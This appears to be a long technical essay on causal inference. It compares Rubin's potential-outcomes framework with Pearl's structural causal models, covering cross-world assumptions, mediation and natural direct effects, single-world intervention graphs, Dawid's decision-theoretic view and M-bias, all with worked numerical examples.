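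Both assumptions hold. Everyone is a complier, so the offer raises the enrollment rate from 0 to 1. It gets type 1 a job, costs type 2 a job and makes no difference to the others, so its effect on employment is (3/4 − e) − (1/4 − e) = 1/2. The ratio is therefore 1/2, whatever e is. But the last two columns give the average effect of enrolling as

(3/4 − e) − (1/4 − e) + e = 1/2 + e,

which could be as large as 3/4.

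A researcher cannot learn e from an experiment that assigns offers. Even if the researcher also controls enrollment, 3/4 of people have jobs with training and 1/4 without it, whatever e is. Ibeling and Icard's claim that all experimentally testable quantities are the same for every e is true only of experiments that set the offer. If a researcher could put people into the course without setting the offer, the share with jobs would be (3/4 − e) + e + e = 3/4 + e, and the researcher could calculate e from it.

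Type 3 causes the discrepancy. These people would have a job if someone put them into the course, since Y(a = 1) = 1. Yet they would not have one if someone put them into the course and also either made them an offer or made no offer. This is impossible in an SCM, where Z must still be either 0 or 1 when we set A to 1. By composition, fixing Z at the value it already takes does not change Y, so Y(a = 1, z) would have to be 1 for that value of z. The table shows no contradiction because it omits the value of Z when A is set to 1.

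The ratio equals the average effect if we also assume that Y(a) = Y(a, z = 1) for every unit. Ibeling and Icard call this outcome decomposition, and note that Joshua Angrist, Imbens and Rubin introduced it in 1996 as a matter of notation. The assumption rules out type 3, so e must be 0. In an SCM, it follows from composition and the exclusion restriction.

Economists who use the ratio therefore rely, usually without saying so, on a rule that SCMs guarantee. The rule is easy to accept here because Type 3 would make sense only if there were a third possibility besides getting an offer and not getting one, such as having no lottery, and if the lottery itself affected people's job prospects. In that case Z should have three values.

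### What a graph leaves out

An SCM contains more information than its DAG and the effects of all interventions combined. In do-notation, E[Y(a)] is written E[Y | do(a)]. The average effect on the treated (ATT) also requires E[Y(0) | A = 1], the average outcome that people who chose training would have had without it. We cannot write this as E[Y | do(0), A = 1], because do(0) sets everyone's treatment to 0, which leaves nobody with A = 1. The ATT requires us to consider the treatment people chose together with the outcome they would have had if someone else had assigned them no training.

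With only two treatments, we can still calculate the missing average from an experiment and a record of what people chose. The average of Y(0) in the whole population is

E[Y(0)] = E[Y(0) | A = 1] · P(A = 1) + E[Y | A = 0] · P(A = 0),

where consistency lets us use the observed outcomes of the untreated in the second term. For the six trainees, an ideal experiment would give E[Y(0)] = 14. Half of them enrolled, and the others earned 12 on average, so

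14 = ½ · E[Y(0) | A = 1] + ½ · 12.

The enrollees would therefore have earned 16 without training. They actually earned 21, so the ATT is 5, as before. With three treatments, the same equation would have two unknown averages, so it could not be solved on its own. In *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested*, Shpitser and Pearl characterize in general which counterfactual probabilities experiments can determine.

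Do-notation also cannot express the share of people a treatment would benefit, since that depends on Y(0) and Y(1) together. Two SCMs can give different values for this share even if they have the same graph and predict the same result for every experiment, as De Lara's two models of a drug's dose do. De Lara shows that an SCM with independent errors adds only one thing to its graph and interventional distributions, a choice about how a unit's outcomes under different treatments are related. A DAG with do-notation is therefore weaker than an SCM, so claiming that Rubin's framework is equivalent to "DAGs" is weaker than claiming that it is equivalent to SCMs.

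We can, however, translate a graph's assumptions into potential outcomes. Suppose a program sends letters to some people at random. The letter L affects interest M, interest affects enrollment A, and enrollment affects earnings Y, so the graph is L → M → A → Y. An unmeasured trait also affects both interest and earnings, which adds a two-headed arrow between M and Y. The missing arrows translate into equalities that hold for every person:

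L(m, a, y) = L

M(l, a, y) = M(l)

A(l, m, y) = A(m)

Y(l, m, a) = Y(a).

The missing two-headed arrows mean that L, the potential values of A, and the potential values of M and Y taken together are three independent groups. M(l) and Y(a) may be related because of the shared trait.

Ibeling and Icard prove that such equalities and independences, together with the rules for potential outcomes, imply everything that the graph implies about probabilities. Their proof covers graphs in which the two-headed arrows divide the variables into separate groups and connect every pair within a group. These include the letter graph and every graph without two-headed arrows. They left open whether the result holds for all other graphs.

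One consequence for the letter graph is that the sum

Σₘ P(Y = y | A = a, M = m, L = l) · P(M = m | L = l)

has the same value for people who got a letter and people who did not, because it equals P(Y(a) = y). This is called a Verma constraint. It is a testable prediction about the observed data, although it is not an ordinary statement that two variables are independent. Researchers usually obtain it from the graph, but Ibeling and Icard derive it using only potential outcomes.

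Some assumptions in Rubin's framework have no counterpart in a graph. For example, a graph cannot show that an offer never discourages anyone from enrolling, because an arrow from the offer (Z) to enrollment (A) allows any kind of effect. An SCM can include this assumption by restricting the equation for A.

### Markus and Weinberger on what "equivalent" means

The philosophical dispute is about whether these translations make the frameworks equivalent. Markus (2021), in *Causal effects and counterfactual conditionals*, accepts only a weak equivalence. Pearl has shown that Rubin's notation can express Pearl's theory, but in Markus's view this does not mean that Rubin's theory is the same as Pearl's. According to a CUNY Graduate Center post about the article, such a translation shows only that Pearl's theory can be written in two equivalent ways. Markus argues that fundamental differences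 between the two theories rule out a stronger equivalence.

Weinberger (2022), in *Comparing Rubin and Pearl's causal modelling frameworks*, replies that Markus makes the wrong comparison. Markus pairs a model in one framework with the corresponding model in the other and points out differences in what they mean. Weinberger thinks we should instead ask whether every situation that one framework can describe can also be described by some model in the other, even if that model is not the obvious counterpart.

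Markus and Weinberger disagree about whether the two frameworks treat related error terms differently. An SCM may assume that two errors are unrelated, while the corresponding Rubin model leaves open whether they are related. Markus counts this as a difference between the frameworks, but Weinberger answers that a different SCM, with a two-headed arrow, allows the errors to be related. Weinberger concedes that the arrow is ambiguous, because a researcher might draw it either because they believe a common cause exists or because they are unsure whether one does. Rubin's framework may have an advantage in being able to express that uncertainty explicitly.

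Markus also makes an argument about variables that must always be equal. If an SCM contains the equation M = Z, we can replace the equation and set M to another value. Markus reads Rubin as allowing two variables that are necessarily equal, which no intervention could separate. Weinberger responds that if the variables are two names for one quantity, including both is merely convenient. If they are different quantities with some noncausal connection, Rubin's framework can list both but does not explain the connection. A temperature expressed in both Celsius and Fahrenheit is an example of the first case. A full table would need an entry for 0°C and 100°F together, which makes no sense, but dropping one scale avoids the problem.

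Weinberger's main test case is consistency, which is a theorem in an SCM but which VanderWeele treats as an empirical assumption that researchers should judge case by case. In the earlier example, a job program works for volunteers but not for people forced to join. Pearl argues that we should then reject any model that predicts a benefit for the people forced to join. Many users of potential outcomes would rather not take a position on compulsory programs when they are studying a voluntary one. Their models therefore imply less, but they can add consistency as an assumption. An SCM user can also build a model that distinguishes the two kinds of program.

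Weinberger concludes that the dispute is about the aims and methods of modeling rather than about causation, but agrees with Markus that Pearl has not proved strong equivalence. Ibeling and Icard's later theorems strengthen Weinberger's case. Any SCM with unique solutions defines a Rubin model, and any Rubin model is a coarser description of a Rubin model that has an SCM. This comes close to equivalence by Weinberger's standard. Markus is still right about models with the same variables, because the table of four types has no SCM unless e = 0 or Z has more values.

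### More general theories

Mathematicians have since developed theories that are more general than both frameworks. In *Counterfactual spaces*, Park, Yang and Icard (2026) begin with two or more worlds, each with its own set of possible events, and a joint probability distribution over all of them. They show that SCMs and potential outcomes are special cases. In their theory, events in different worlds can be independent, identical or anything in between, whereas an SCM requires the worlds to share the same error terms and every equation that an intervention has not replaced.

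Suppose a student skipped a revision class and failed the exam. An ordinary SCM can give the probability that the student would have passed if someone had forced them to attend. We might instead ask whether they would have passed if we had observed them attending. Their motivation might then have been different too, since perhaps only a more motivated student would have gone. Potential outcomes can express the probability that a student would pass with the class and fail without it. Park and colleagues' framework can express all three because it treats intervention and counterfactual comparison as separate ideas. Pearl's ladder of causation instead places counterfactuals on a higher rung, built on interventions.

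Other work relaxes the definition of an SCM. Halpern and Peters, in *Reasoning about Causal Models with Infinitely Many Variables*, extend Halpern's axioms to systems that change in continuous time. Their models assign each intervention a set of possible joint values for the variables, and this set may be empty. Ibeling and Icard point out that these models are neither more nor less general than Rubin models, which allow only one value for each potential outcome but can define Y(a) while leaving M(a) undefined. Barbero (2026), in *Axiomatizations of causal reasoning under indeterministic causal laws*, studies laws that do not fix a single value for each effect, an extension Halpern suggested in 2000.

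### Equal theorems and equal usefulness

None of these results shows that the frameworks are equally useful. A proof of equivalence shows that a derivation exists in each language, but not that a researcher would find it in both or notice which assumptions it needs. Ibeling and Icard deliberately leave aside which framework is more natural in practice. In the letter example, three arrows and one two-headed arrow replace four equalities and an independence statement, and a graph makes the open paths easy to see. But the graph would not have revealed the assumption that nobody responds to an offer by doing the opposite.

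Weinberger sees another practical advantage in Rubin's notation, which gives each unit a subscript i. The subscript reminds researchers that a population average combines effects on different individuals, which is easy to forget when working with a joint probability distribution. Pearl's approach encourages them to build a general model for answering many questions. That model has to include relationships that a single study might never need, and a mistake in any of them could affect the answers.

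## Which assumptions can no experiment test?

An experiment can show what a person earns with training or without it, but never both. A cross-world assumption relates potential outcomes that cannot occur together because they require incompatible treatments, so no experiment can test it directly.

An SCM with independent errors contains many of them. In the job-training model, e₂ amounts to the pair A(l = 0) and A(l = 1), and e₃ to the four values of Y(l, a). If these two error terms are independent, then whether somebody would enroll after finishing school is unrelated to how they would fare if they had not finished:

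A(l = 1) ⟂ Y(l = 0, a).

To check this, a researcher would need the same person both to finish school and not to finish it.

### Counting the assumptions

Wang and colleagues calculate how much each assumption restricts the model when L, A and Y are all yes-or-no variables (Y might record whether someone has a job). Seven yes-or-no values then fully describe a person: L, the two values of A(l) and the four values of Y(l, a). These values can combine in 2⁷ = 128 ways, and each combination has some share of the population. The dimension of the model is the number of shares that can vary freely, which is 127 because the shares must add up to 1.

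Each independence assumption is a set of equations that the shares must satisfy. Ignorability requires enrollment to be independent of Y(a) for each of two treatments at each of two levels of schooling. Independence between two yes-or-no variables takes one equation, so ignorability removes 4 dimensions and leaves 123. Strong ignorability requires enrollment to be independent of the pair Y(0) and Y(1) at each level of schooling. The pair has four possible values, so independence takes three equations at each level, which removes 6 dimensions and leaves 121.

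With independent errors, we only need the distribution of each error term. That requires one number for L, 4 − 1 = 3 for the pair of values A(l), and 2⁴ − 1 = 15 for the four values of Y(l, a), for a total of 19.

Independent errors therefore impose 104 more constraints than ignorability, and the average treatment effect (ATE) needs none of them. A few of the 104 are testable in principle. If a researcher could record how much schooling people would have chosen and then assign their schooling at random, they could test whether L is independent of A(l). Such experiments can also test whether L, A(l) and Y(l, a) are mutually independent for each l and a. These tests cover 14 equations, two for L and A(l) and three more for each of the four variables Y(l, a).

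A model with only those 14 constraints, which we can call the single-world model, has 113 dimensions. It belongs to a class that Robins introduced in 1986 under the name "finest fully randomized causally interpretable structured tree graph". He was extending Neyman's framework to treatments at several points in time (Shpitser, Richardson and Robins, 2020, *Multivariate Counterfactual Systems And Causal Graphical Models*).

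| Assumption | Constraints | Dimensions left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 127 |
| Ignorability | 4 | 123 |
| Strong ignorability | 6 | 121 |
| Single-world model | 14 | 113 |
| Independent errors | 108 | 19 |

The remaining 94 constraints all cross worlds.

### The natural direct effect

Those constraints become useful when we ask how a treatment works. Robins and Richardson (2010), in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*, consider a trial that randomly assigns smokers to continue (A = 1) or quit (A = 0). M is whether they later have high blood pressure, and Y is whether they have a heart attack. We want to know how much of the harm from smoking does not occur through blood pressure. Suppose the results are as follows.

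| | High blood pressure | Heart attacks if high | Heart attacks if normal | Heart attacks overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 60% | 30% | 10% | 22% |
| Quitters | 20% | 15% | 5% | 7% |

The total effect is 15 percentage points. One way to isolate the direct part is to fix everyone's blood pressure at the same level m, which gives the controlled direct effect E[Y(1, m) − Y(0, m)]. If nothing else influences both blood pressure and heart attacks, this effect is 5 points at normal blood pressure and 15 points at high blood pressure.

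The natural direct effect instead lets each person keep the blood pressure they would have as a quitter, M(0):

NDE = E[Y(1, M(0))] − E[Y(0)].

Robins and Sander Greenland defined this quantity in 1992 as the "pure" direct effect, and Pearl later renamed it. The rest of the total effect, E[Y(1)] − E[Y(1, M(0))], is an indirect effect through blood pressure.

The trial measures E[Y(0)], but Y(1, M(0)) requires a person to smoke and to have the blood pressure of someone who quit. Pearl's mediation formula gets its average in three steps:

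E[Y(1, M(0))] = Σₘ E[Y(1, m) | M(0) = m] · P(M(0) = m)

= Σₘ E[Y(1, m)] · P(M(0) = m)  **(cross-world step)**

= Σₘ E[Y | A = 1, M = m] · P(M = m | A = 0).

The first line follows from the laws of probability. The marked line assumes Y(1, m) ⟂ M(0), so that a person's blood pressure as a quitter gives no information about their risk as a smoker. The last line uses consistency, the random assignment of smoking, and the absence of confounding between blood pressure and heart attacks among smokers. With the figures above,

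E[Y(1, M(0))] = 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.14.

The natural direct effect is therefore 14 − 7 = 7 points, and the indirect effect is the other 8.

An experiment can test the last line. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (Robins, Richardson and Shpitser, 2020) describes a four-group trial that randomizes both smoking and blood pressure. If smokers assigned high blood pressure have a different rate of heart attacks from smokers who develop it themselves, there is confounding. But no such trial can test the marked line. Researchers would have to make someone quit smoking, record their blood pressure, return them to their original state, and then make them smoke with the recorded blood pressure. This is impossible if, for example, the outcome is death. It could work only in the rare cases where the effects of one treatment disappear before the next begins.

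### How the hidden step can go wrong

Robins and Richardson construct a case in which the formula fails even though every test succeeds. Suppose some people's bodies produce a substance, U, that lowers blood pressure by binding to a receptor in the neck. In smokers, nicotine occupies the receptor and prevents this. U also damages the arteries of the heart, but only when other chemicals in tobacco smoke, such as tar, are present. U therefore affects blood pressure but not heart attacks in quitters, and heart attacks but not blood pressure in smokers, so neither group has any confounding.

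We can choose numbers that reproduce the trial exactly. Let half the population have U. If they quit, none of them would have high blood pressure, compared with 40% of the others. If they smoked, 50% of them would have a heart attack with high blood pressure and 16% with normal blood pressure, compared with 10% and 4% of the others. Then

E[Y(1, M(0))] = ½ × 0.16 + ½ × (0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.04) = 0.112.

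The true natural direct effect is 4.2 points, so the formula's answer of 7 is two-thirds too high. Even the trial with four groups would not reveal this error, because U affects both variables only in the combination of worlds that no one can observe. Robins, Richardson and Shpitser give a similar example based on studies of a drug for river blindness.

Even independent errors are not always enough to identify the natural direct effect. Suppose smoking also changes people's weight, and weight affects both blood pressure and heart attacks. Then Y(1, M(0)), whether a person would have a heart attack if they smoked but had the blood pressure they would have as a quitter, depends on their weight both as a smoker and as a quitter. Robins and Richardson give two further assumptions, either of which would identify the effect, but they lead to different formulas, and we cannot tell from the data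 which is right.

### What can we learn without the cross-world step?

The single-world model still puts limits on the natural direct effect. We can write

E[Y(1, M(0))] = P(Y(1, 0) = 1 and M(0) = 0) + P(Y(1, 1) = 1 and M(0) = 1).

The trial gives the probability of each event but not the probability that both events in a pair occur. If two events have probabilities p and q, the probability that both occur is at least p + q − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of p and q. For the first pair, the probabilities are 0.10 and 0.80, so the probability of both is between 0 and 0.10. For the second pair, they are 0.30 and 0.20, so it is between 0 and 0.20. The natural direct effect could therefore be anything from −7 to 23 percentage points.

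The bounds are much tighter when nearly everyone in the control group has the same value of M. If only 2% of quitters had high blood pressure and the other rates stayed the same, the effect would have to be between 2.8 and 6.8 points. Robins and Richardson say such bounds can be "quite informative". Nabi and Benkeser (2026) warn in *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* that they can be wide and are not always the narrowest possible.

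Another option is to estimate an interventional effect instead. This means assigning each person a blood pressure drawn at random from the distribution among quitters, rather than their own M(0). Smokers assigned blood pressure this way would have heart attacks at a rate of 14%, even in the example with U, and estimating this rate requires no cross-world assumption. But the result may not describe how smoking works. Suppose smoking raised blood pressure only in people whose hearts were unaffected by high blood pressure. Smoking would then harm nobody through blood pressure, yet an interventional indirect effect could be positive, because the random draws would give high blood pressure to other people. Nabi and Benkeser add that doctors would rarely assign blood pressure this way.

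Separable effects are defined by splitting the treatment into components. Pearl had defended the natural direct effect with examples such as a new nicotine-free cigarette. If nicotine causes heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, and the other components of smoke do not affect blood pressure, smokers who switched to the new cigarette would have the blood pressure of quitters and the other risks of smokers. Their heart attack outcome would therefore be Y(1, M(0)).

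Robins and Richardson point out that this story is about an intervention on nicotine and never mentions setting blood pressure. Let N be exposure to nicotine and O exposure to everything else in the smoke. In the original trial, N and O both equal A. If N affects heart attacks only through M, O does not affect M, and there is no confounding between M and Y even when N and O differ, then

E[Y(n = 0, o = 1)] = Σₘ E[Y | O = 1, M = m] · P(M = m | N = 0)

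= Σₘ E[Y | A = 1, M = m] · P(M = m | A = 0).

This is the same mediation formula, but it now predicts the result of a possible trial. If researchers assigned people to nicotine-free cigarettes, the formula predicts that 14% would have heart attacks. In the example with U, only 11.2% would, so the trial would show that the prediction is wrong. *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* (Miles, 2022) also uses separable effects as a condition under which an interventional effect can measure mediation.

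Not every treatment can be divided this way. Robins and Richardson imagine that nicotine acts on identical receptors in the neck and the heart, raising blood pressure through one and damaging arteries through the other. Removing nicotine would then remove both effects. To separate the effects, they propose chemically tagged nicotine and a "nano-cage" that would keep it away from the neck. *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (Andrews and Didelez, 2020) adds that if treatment changes another variable that affects both M and Y, separable effects may no longer isolate mediation through M.

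Nabi and Benkeser propose a different approach for some preventive treatments. Suppose a vaccine can prevent infection but never cause it, and a trait S, present before vaccination, determines exactly who would be infected without the vaccine. Then M(0), a person's infection status without the vaccine, equals S, and Y(1, M(0)) is the outcome of vaccinating people and setting their infection status according to S. If S can be measured, researchers can partly test whether it predicts who gets infected. Nabi and Benkeser do not claim that such traits exist in most applications.

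### Should researchers assume independent errors anyway?

*Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) describes a field divided into "skeptics" and "advocates" of Pearl's structural models. Robins and Richardson explain the skeptics' objection. A researcher who assumes independent errors in the example with U will believe that the direct effect is 7 points, and no experiment on smoking and blood pressure could correct this belief. Karl Popper held that a scientific theory must be open to refutation, so a follower of his would not call this belief scientific.

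Pearl replies that the quantity matters in practice, as the cigarette example shows, and that causes exist whether or not anyone can manipulate them. He answers Holland's slogan "no causation without manipulation" with "causation before manipulation". An advocate of structural causal models can also argue that potential values of different variables are related only if they share a cause, and that the graph should include every such cause. On this view, the graph without U was wrong because it lacked a two-headed arrow between M and Y.

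That defends the theory, but it does not help a researcher who does not know that U exists. Robins, Richardson and Shpitser also note a drawback of adding the arrow, since the graph would no longer show that the controlled direct effects can be computed from the trial. But they accept that finding no confounding in a four-group trial should usually make a researcher more confident in the cross-world assumption.

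Robins and Richardson concede that the line between testable and untestable assumptions is less sharp than strict skeptics suggest. Many experiments are unethical or impractical. Even a feasible one requires assuming that its participants resemble the population of interest and that the intervention changes only what it is meant to. Still, an experiment that is hard to carry out differs from one that nobody can describe. Where a treatment has separable parts, naming them gives researchers something to test, which is a good reason to name them before assuming independent errors.

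### Splitting the treatment node

Some researchers avoided combining graphs with potential outcomes because they thought it required assuming independent errors. Richardson and Robins, in *Single World Intervention Graphs*, show that it does not. A single-world intervention graph (SWIG) displays potential outcomes under one chosen intervention. A SWIG for job training starts from the usual graph, in which L → A, L → Y and A → Y.

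1. Split A into two nodes. One, still called A, is the treatment the person would choose, and it keeps the arrow from L. The other, a, is the treatment the researcher sets, and it takes over the arrow to Y. No arrow connects the two.
2. Relabel everything that a affects. Earnings become Y(a), while schooling remains L.

The result is

A ← L → Y(a) ← a.

The node a is a constant, so it cannot transmit any association. The only path between A and Y(a) runs through L, and adjusting for L blocks it. By the ordinary rule for blocked paths,

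A ⟂ Y(a) | L,

which is ignorability. The original graph could not state this, because it did not contain Y(a).

Setting a to 0 gives a SWIG with Y(0), and setting it to 1 gives one with Y(1). No SWIG contains both, so we cannot read from one that A is independent of the pair (Y(0), Y(1)), which strong ignorability requires. Strong ignorability can fail even when both SWIGs are correct, as it does for the doctor who treats patients exactly when two coin flips agree.

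The relabeling also explains why the back-door criterion excludes consequences of treatment. If the program awards a certificate, C, the SWIG contains C(a), the certificate a person would have under the assigned treatment. The observed C is a different variable for anyone whose choice was not a, so the graph does not justify adjusting for it. Pearl needs a separate condition to rule this out. Richardson and Robins use the same relabeling to correct an example in Pearl's textbook. Pearl had concluded that a graph did not imply a certain independence between a later treatment and a potential outcome, but the corresponding SWIG shows that it does.

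Because a SWIG contains both the treatment people chose and the outcome they would have under another treatment, it can also express the average effect on the treated (ATT), which do-notation cannot.

### Dawid's case against potential outcomes

SWIGs avoid assumptions about how Y(0) and Y(1) are related, but they still assume that both exist for each person. The statistician Philip Dawid rejected that assumption in *Causal Inference without Counterfactuals* (2000). According to the University of Oxford's *Frameworks for Statistical Causality*, Dawid considers potential outcomes "metaphysical" and thinks researchers who use them are tempted to draw conclusions that data cannot justify. De Lara's two models of a drug's dose illustrate this danger because they give the same results for every trial but different results for individual patients.

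Dawid's alternative treats causal inference as a decision problem. A variable F records the regime, meaning how treatment comes about. F = ∅ means that people choose for themselves, and F = a means that someone sets the treatment to a. The ATE is then

E[Y | F = 1] − E[Y | F = 0],

a comparison between two distributions of a single outcome Y. To estimate it from observational data, we can assume that the regime does not affect the covariates, L ⟂ F, and that it does not affect the outcome once we know treatment and covariates, Y ⟂ F | A, L. With overlap, these give the adjustment formula:

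E[Y | F = a] = Σₗ E[Y | F = a, L = l] · P(L = l | F = a)

= Σₗ E[Y | F = ∅, A = a, L = l] · P(L = l | F = ∅).

The second assumption replaces both consistency and ignorability. In the job-training example, it means that among people with the same schooling, those who volunteer for the course and those whom an agency assigns to it do equally well on average. An experiment can check this by comparing the two groups, with no need to know what would have happened to anyone under a different treatment.

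Richardson and Robins (2023), in *Potential outcome and decision theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, reply that the two approaches differ little. They share Dawid's wish for transparent, testable assumptions and his distrust of independent errors, and they reformulate his theory so that it has the same structure as SWIGs. On their account, a researcher can use potential outcomes as a notation without assuming anything about how they are related across worlds.

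If Dawid is right, the only losses are among quantities that depend on several potential outcomes of the same unit. The table extends an earlier one by Robins and Richardson. Its last two columns apply to a trial like the one on smoking, with no confounding in either group.

| Estimand | Defined without potential outcomes? | Identified in the single-world model? | Identified with independent errors? |
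|---|---|---|---|
| ATE | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Controlled direct effect | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ATT | With an extra variable | Yes | Yes |
| Natural direct effect | No | Bounds only | Yes |
| Share of people who benefit | No | Bounds only | Bounds only |

The average treatment effect on the treated (ATT) can be defined without potential outcomes by adding a variable for the treatment a person would have chosen, which researchers would have to record before assigning a treatment. Effects conditional on covariates and separable effects can also be defined without potential outcomes. Robins and Richardson suggest that someone who rejects potential outcomes could define the natural direct effect of smoking as the effect of nicotine-free cigarettes compared with quitting.

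An experiment can also estimate the difference between the median outcomes with and without treatment, because this compares two separate distributions, but it can't estimate the median of the unit effects. It also can't show what Alice would earn if she had gone to college, unless that means what people like her earn, on average, when someone sends them there.

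## Should one adjust for everything measured before treatment?

Ignorability can hold with one set of covariates and fail with another, so a researcher has to choose which covariates to include in L. Many statisticians would include everything measured before treatment. Paul Rosenbaum wrote in a 2002 textbook that researchers have "no reason to avoid adjustment" for anything that describes people before treatment, and *To Adjust or Not to Adjust?* (Ding and Miratrix, 2014) quotes this line as typical. Each added covariate seems to make the treated and untreated groups more alike, as randomization would.

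Rubin gave similar advice in a 2007 article in *Statistics in Medicine* about propensity scores, the probabilities of treatment given the covariates. In a letter to the journal the next year, Ian Shrier asked whether the method could produce more bias than a crude comparison of treated and untreated people. Shrier had in mind the graph

A ← U₁ → L ← U₂ → Y,

where U₁ and U₂ are unmeasured. With U₁ and U₂ drawn at the top, it looks like the letter M. L is a collider, so the path between A and Y is blocked until somebody adjusts for L. Epidemiologists call the bias that adjustment then creates M-bias.

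Sjölander (2009), in *Propensity scores and M‐structures*, noted that Rubin's first reply did not discuss the question, and answered that propensity scores do create a bias in this graph. Pearl (2008), in *Remarks on the Method of Propensity Score*, gave the same answer. Even if unmeasured covariates are balanced between the treated and untreated groups as a whole, they may not be balanced between treated and untreated people with equal scores.

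Rubin's article used data from the American tobacco litigation, with seat-belt use as one of the covariates. *Myth, Confusion, and Science in Causal Analysis*, a draft letter by Pearl (2009), takes this as an example. Wearing a seat belt affects neither smoking nor lung cancer, but it may reflect a person's attitudes to social norms (U₁), which influence smoking, and to health and safety (U₂), which influence cancer risk. If the two attitudes are unrelated, they do not bias a plain comparison of smokers and nonsmokers. Among seat-belt wearers, however, people who care little about norms probably care about safety. Smokers in this group would tend to look after their health in other ways, which would make smoking seem less harmful than it is.

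In his second reply, Rubin rejected the letters. Pearl quotes him as calling it "nonscientific ad hockery" to avoid some observed covariates. He argued that a Bayesian should condition on everything observed. Rubin also thought M-bias was rare, and compared it to "trying to balance a multidimensional cone on its point". Pearl answered that two causes can be independent without a lucky balance. For example, if a bell tends to ring when two tossed coins land the same way, the coins are independent however strongly the bell responds to them.

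### Two coins and a covariate

Gorbach, de Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Complementary strengths of the Neyman-Rubin and graphical causal frameworks*, give an extreme example, also with two coins. U₁ is 1 with probability 0.6, U₂ is 1 with probability 0.4, and L is 1 if the coins differ. Treatment goes to 90% of people with U₁ = 1 and 10% of the others. It lowers the chance that Y = 1 from 90% to 10% for people with U₂ = 1, and raises it from 10% to 90% for everyone else. Therefore

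E[Y(1)] = 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.58

E[Y(0)] = 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42,

and the ATE is 0.16. Treatment depends only on U₁ and the potential outcomes only on U₂, so the unadjusted comparison gives 0.16 as well.

We now adjust for L. Among people with L = 1, those with U₁ = 1 and U₂ = 0 make up 0.36 of the population, and those with U₁ = 0 and U₂ = 1 make up 0.16. The treated members of these two groups are 0.36 × 0.9 = 0.324 and 0.16 × 0.1 = 0.016 of the population. So among people with L = 1, 95% of the treated have U₂ = 0, compared with only 20% of the untreated. In the population as a whole, 60% of both treated and untreated people have U₂ = 0, so adjustment has created the imbalance that Pearl described.

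| | Share of population | Y = 1 if treated | Y = 1 if untreated | Difference | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L = 1 | 0.52 | 0.862 | 0.740 | 0.122 | 0.308 |
| L = 0 | 0.48 | 0.180 | 0.180 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone | 1 | 0.580 | 0.420 | 0.160 | 0.160 |

The adjusted estimate is 0.52 × 0.122 + 0.48 × 0 = 0.064, less than half the true effect. Gorbach and colleagues report the two results as −0.16 and −0.06, but both are positive when calculated from the probabilities they state.

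The table also bears on Rubin's Bayesian argument. Averaging the true effects for L = 1 and L = 0 would give the right answer, but one can't calculate the true effect for L = 1 from the data. Since one can still calculate the average effect for everyone, Pearl denies that a Bayesian who wants that average must analyze each group separately.

The two frameworks are consistent here. In potential-outcome notation, A ⟂ Y(a) is true in this example and A ⟂ Y(a) | L is false, which is easier to notice from the graph.

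Researchers can also condition on a collider unintentionally by restricting whom they study. Gorbach and colleagues cite research by Zetterstrom and Waernbaum on whether very premature birth affects a child's risk of type 1 diabetes. The study included only children whose mothers did not have diabetes. If a mother's social circumstances affect both premature birth and her own diabetes, and her genes affect both her own diabetes and her child's, the restriction opens the path in the M.

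### How large is M-bias?

Ding and Miratrix calculate the bias in a linear model where every variable has mean 0 and variance 1 and the treatment has no effect. Let b₁, b₂, b₃ and b₄ be the strengths of the four arrows in the M, from left to right. The covariance of A and L is then b₁b₂, that of L and Y is b₃b₄, and that of A and Y is zero. A regression of Y on A and L gives A the coefficient

[Cov(A, Y) − Cov(A, L) · Cov(L, Y)] / [1 − Cov(A, L)²] = −b₁b₂b₃b₄ / (1 − b₁²b₂²).

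All of this is bias, but it is usually small because it depends on a product of four fractions. If each arrow has a strength of 0.3, the bias is −0.008. An ordinary confounder with two arrows of that strength would bias the unadjusted comparison by 0.09, eleven times as much. M-bias grows quickly as the arrows get stronger. Its size is 0.07 when all four are 0.5 and 0.32 when they are 0.7, close to the largest value the model allows. Ding and Miratrix also cite a simulation by Liu and colleagues, who found little M-bias in most of 178 scenarios.

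The exact M may also be rare. Imbens argues that it is easy to think of reasons for an arrow in a causal graph but hard to convince an audience that one is absent, especially in the social sciences. The M requires that the two unmeasured causes be unrelated and that L affect neither treatment nor outcome. Ding and Miratrix point out that attitudes to norms and to safety probably share causes such as income and family background, and people who care about their health are less likely to smoke. They find similar problems in other published examples. In one, about antidepressants and lung cancer, L is heart disease, U₁ is depression and U₂ is smoking, but depression probably makes people more likely to smoke.

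These extra links usually favor adjustment. If U₁ and U₂ have correlation ρ, the unadjusted comparison has bias b₁b₄ρ, and L partly stands in for both causes. When ρ and the coefficients on all four arrows are 0.2, adjusting for L removes 29% of the bias.

L may also be a confounder itself, with an arrow of strength k₁ to treatment and one of strength k₂ to the outcome. With U₁ and U₂ unrelated again, the two biases are

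unadjusted: b₁b₂k₂ + b₃b₄k₁ + k₁k₂

adjusted: −b₁b₂b₃b₄ / [1 − (b₁b₂ + k₁)²].

If every arrow has a coefficient of 0.2, the bias is 0.056 without adjustment for L and −0.0017 with it. A single extra arrow is enough to make both choices biased. With an arrow from L to A but none from L to Y, the bias is 0.008 without adjustment and −0.0017 with it.

Ding and Miratrix conclude that, in linear systems, adjusting for all pretreatment covariates is reasonable except in extreme cases. Pearl (2015), in *Comment on Ding and Miratrix*, accepts their analysis but not this conclusion, because their examples use positive correlations. If U₁ and U₂ are positively correlated but push L in opposite directions, M-bias adds to the confounding instead of offsetting it. Ding and Miratrix (2015), in *Reply to Professor Pearl’s Comment*, answer that they found no such pattern in the published examples and that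 the penalty is modest. They report 17% more bias when all five parameters have absolute value 0.2, though their formula gives 13%.

In *M-bias, Butterfly Bias, and Butterfly Bias with Correlated Causes*, Thoemmes (2015) checked millions of combinations of positive and negative arrow strengths. The table gives the share of combinations in which adjusting for L changed the size of the bias by at least 0.05.

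| Graph | Adjusting is better | Little difference | Adjusting is worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| M with correlated causes | 6% | 81% | 13% |
| M in which L is also a confounder | 62.5% | 32.5% | 5% |
| Both | 50% | 41% | 9% |

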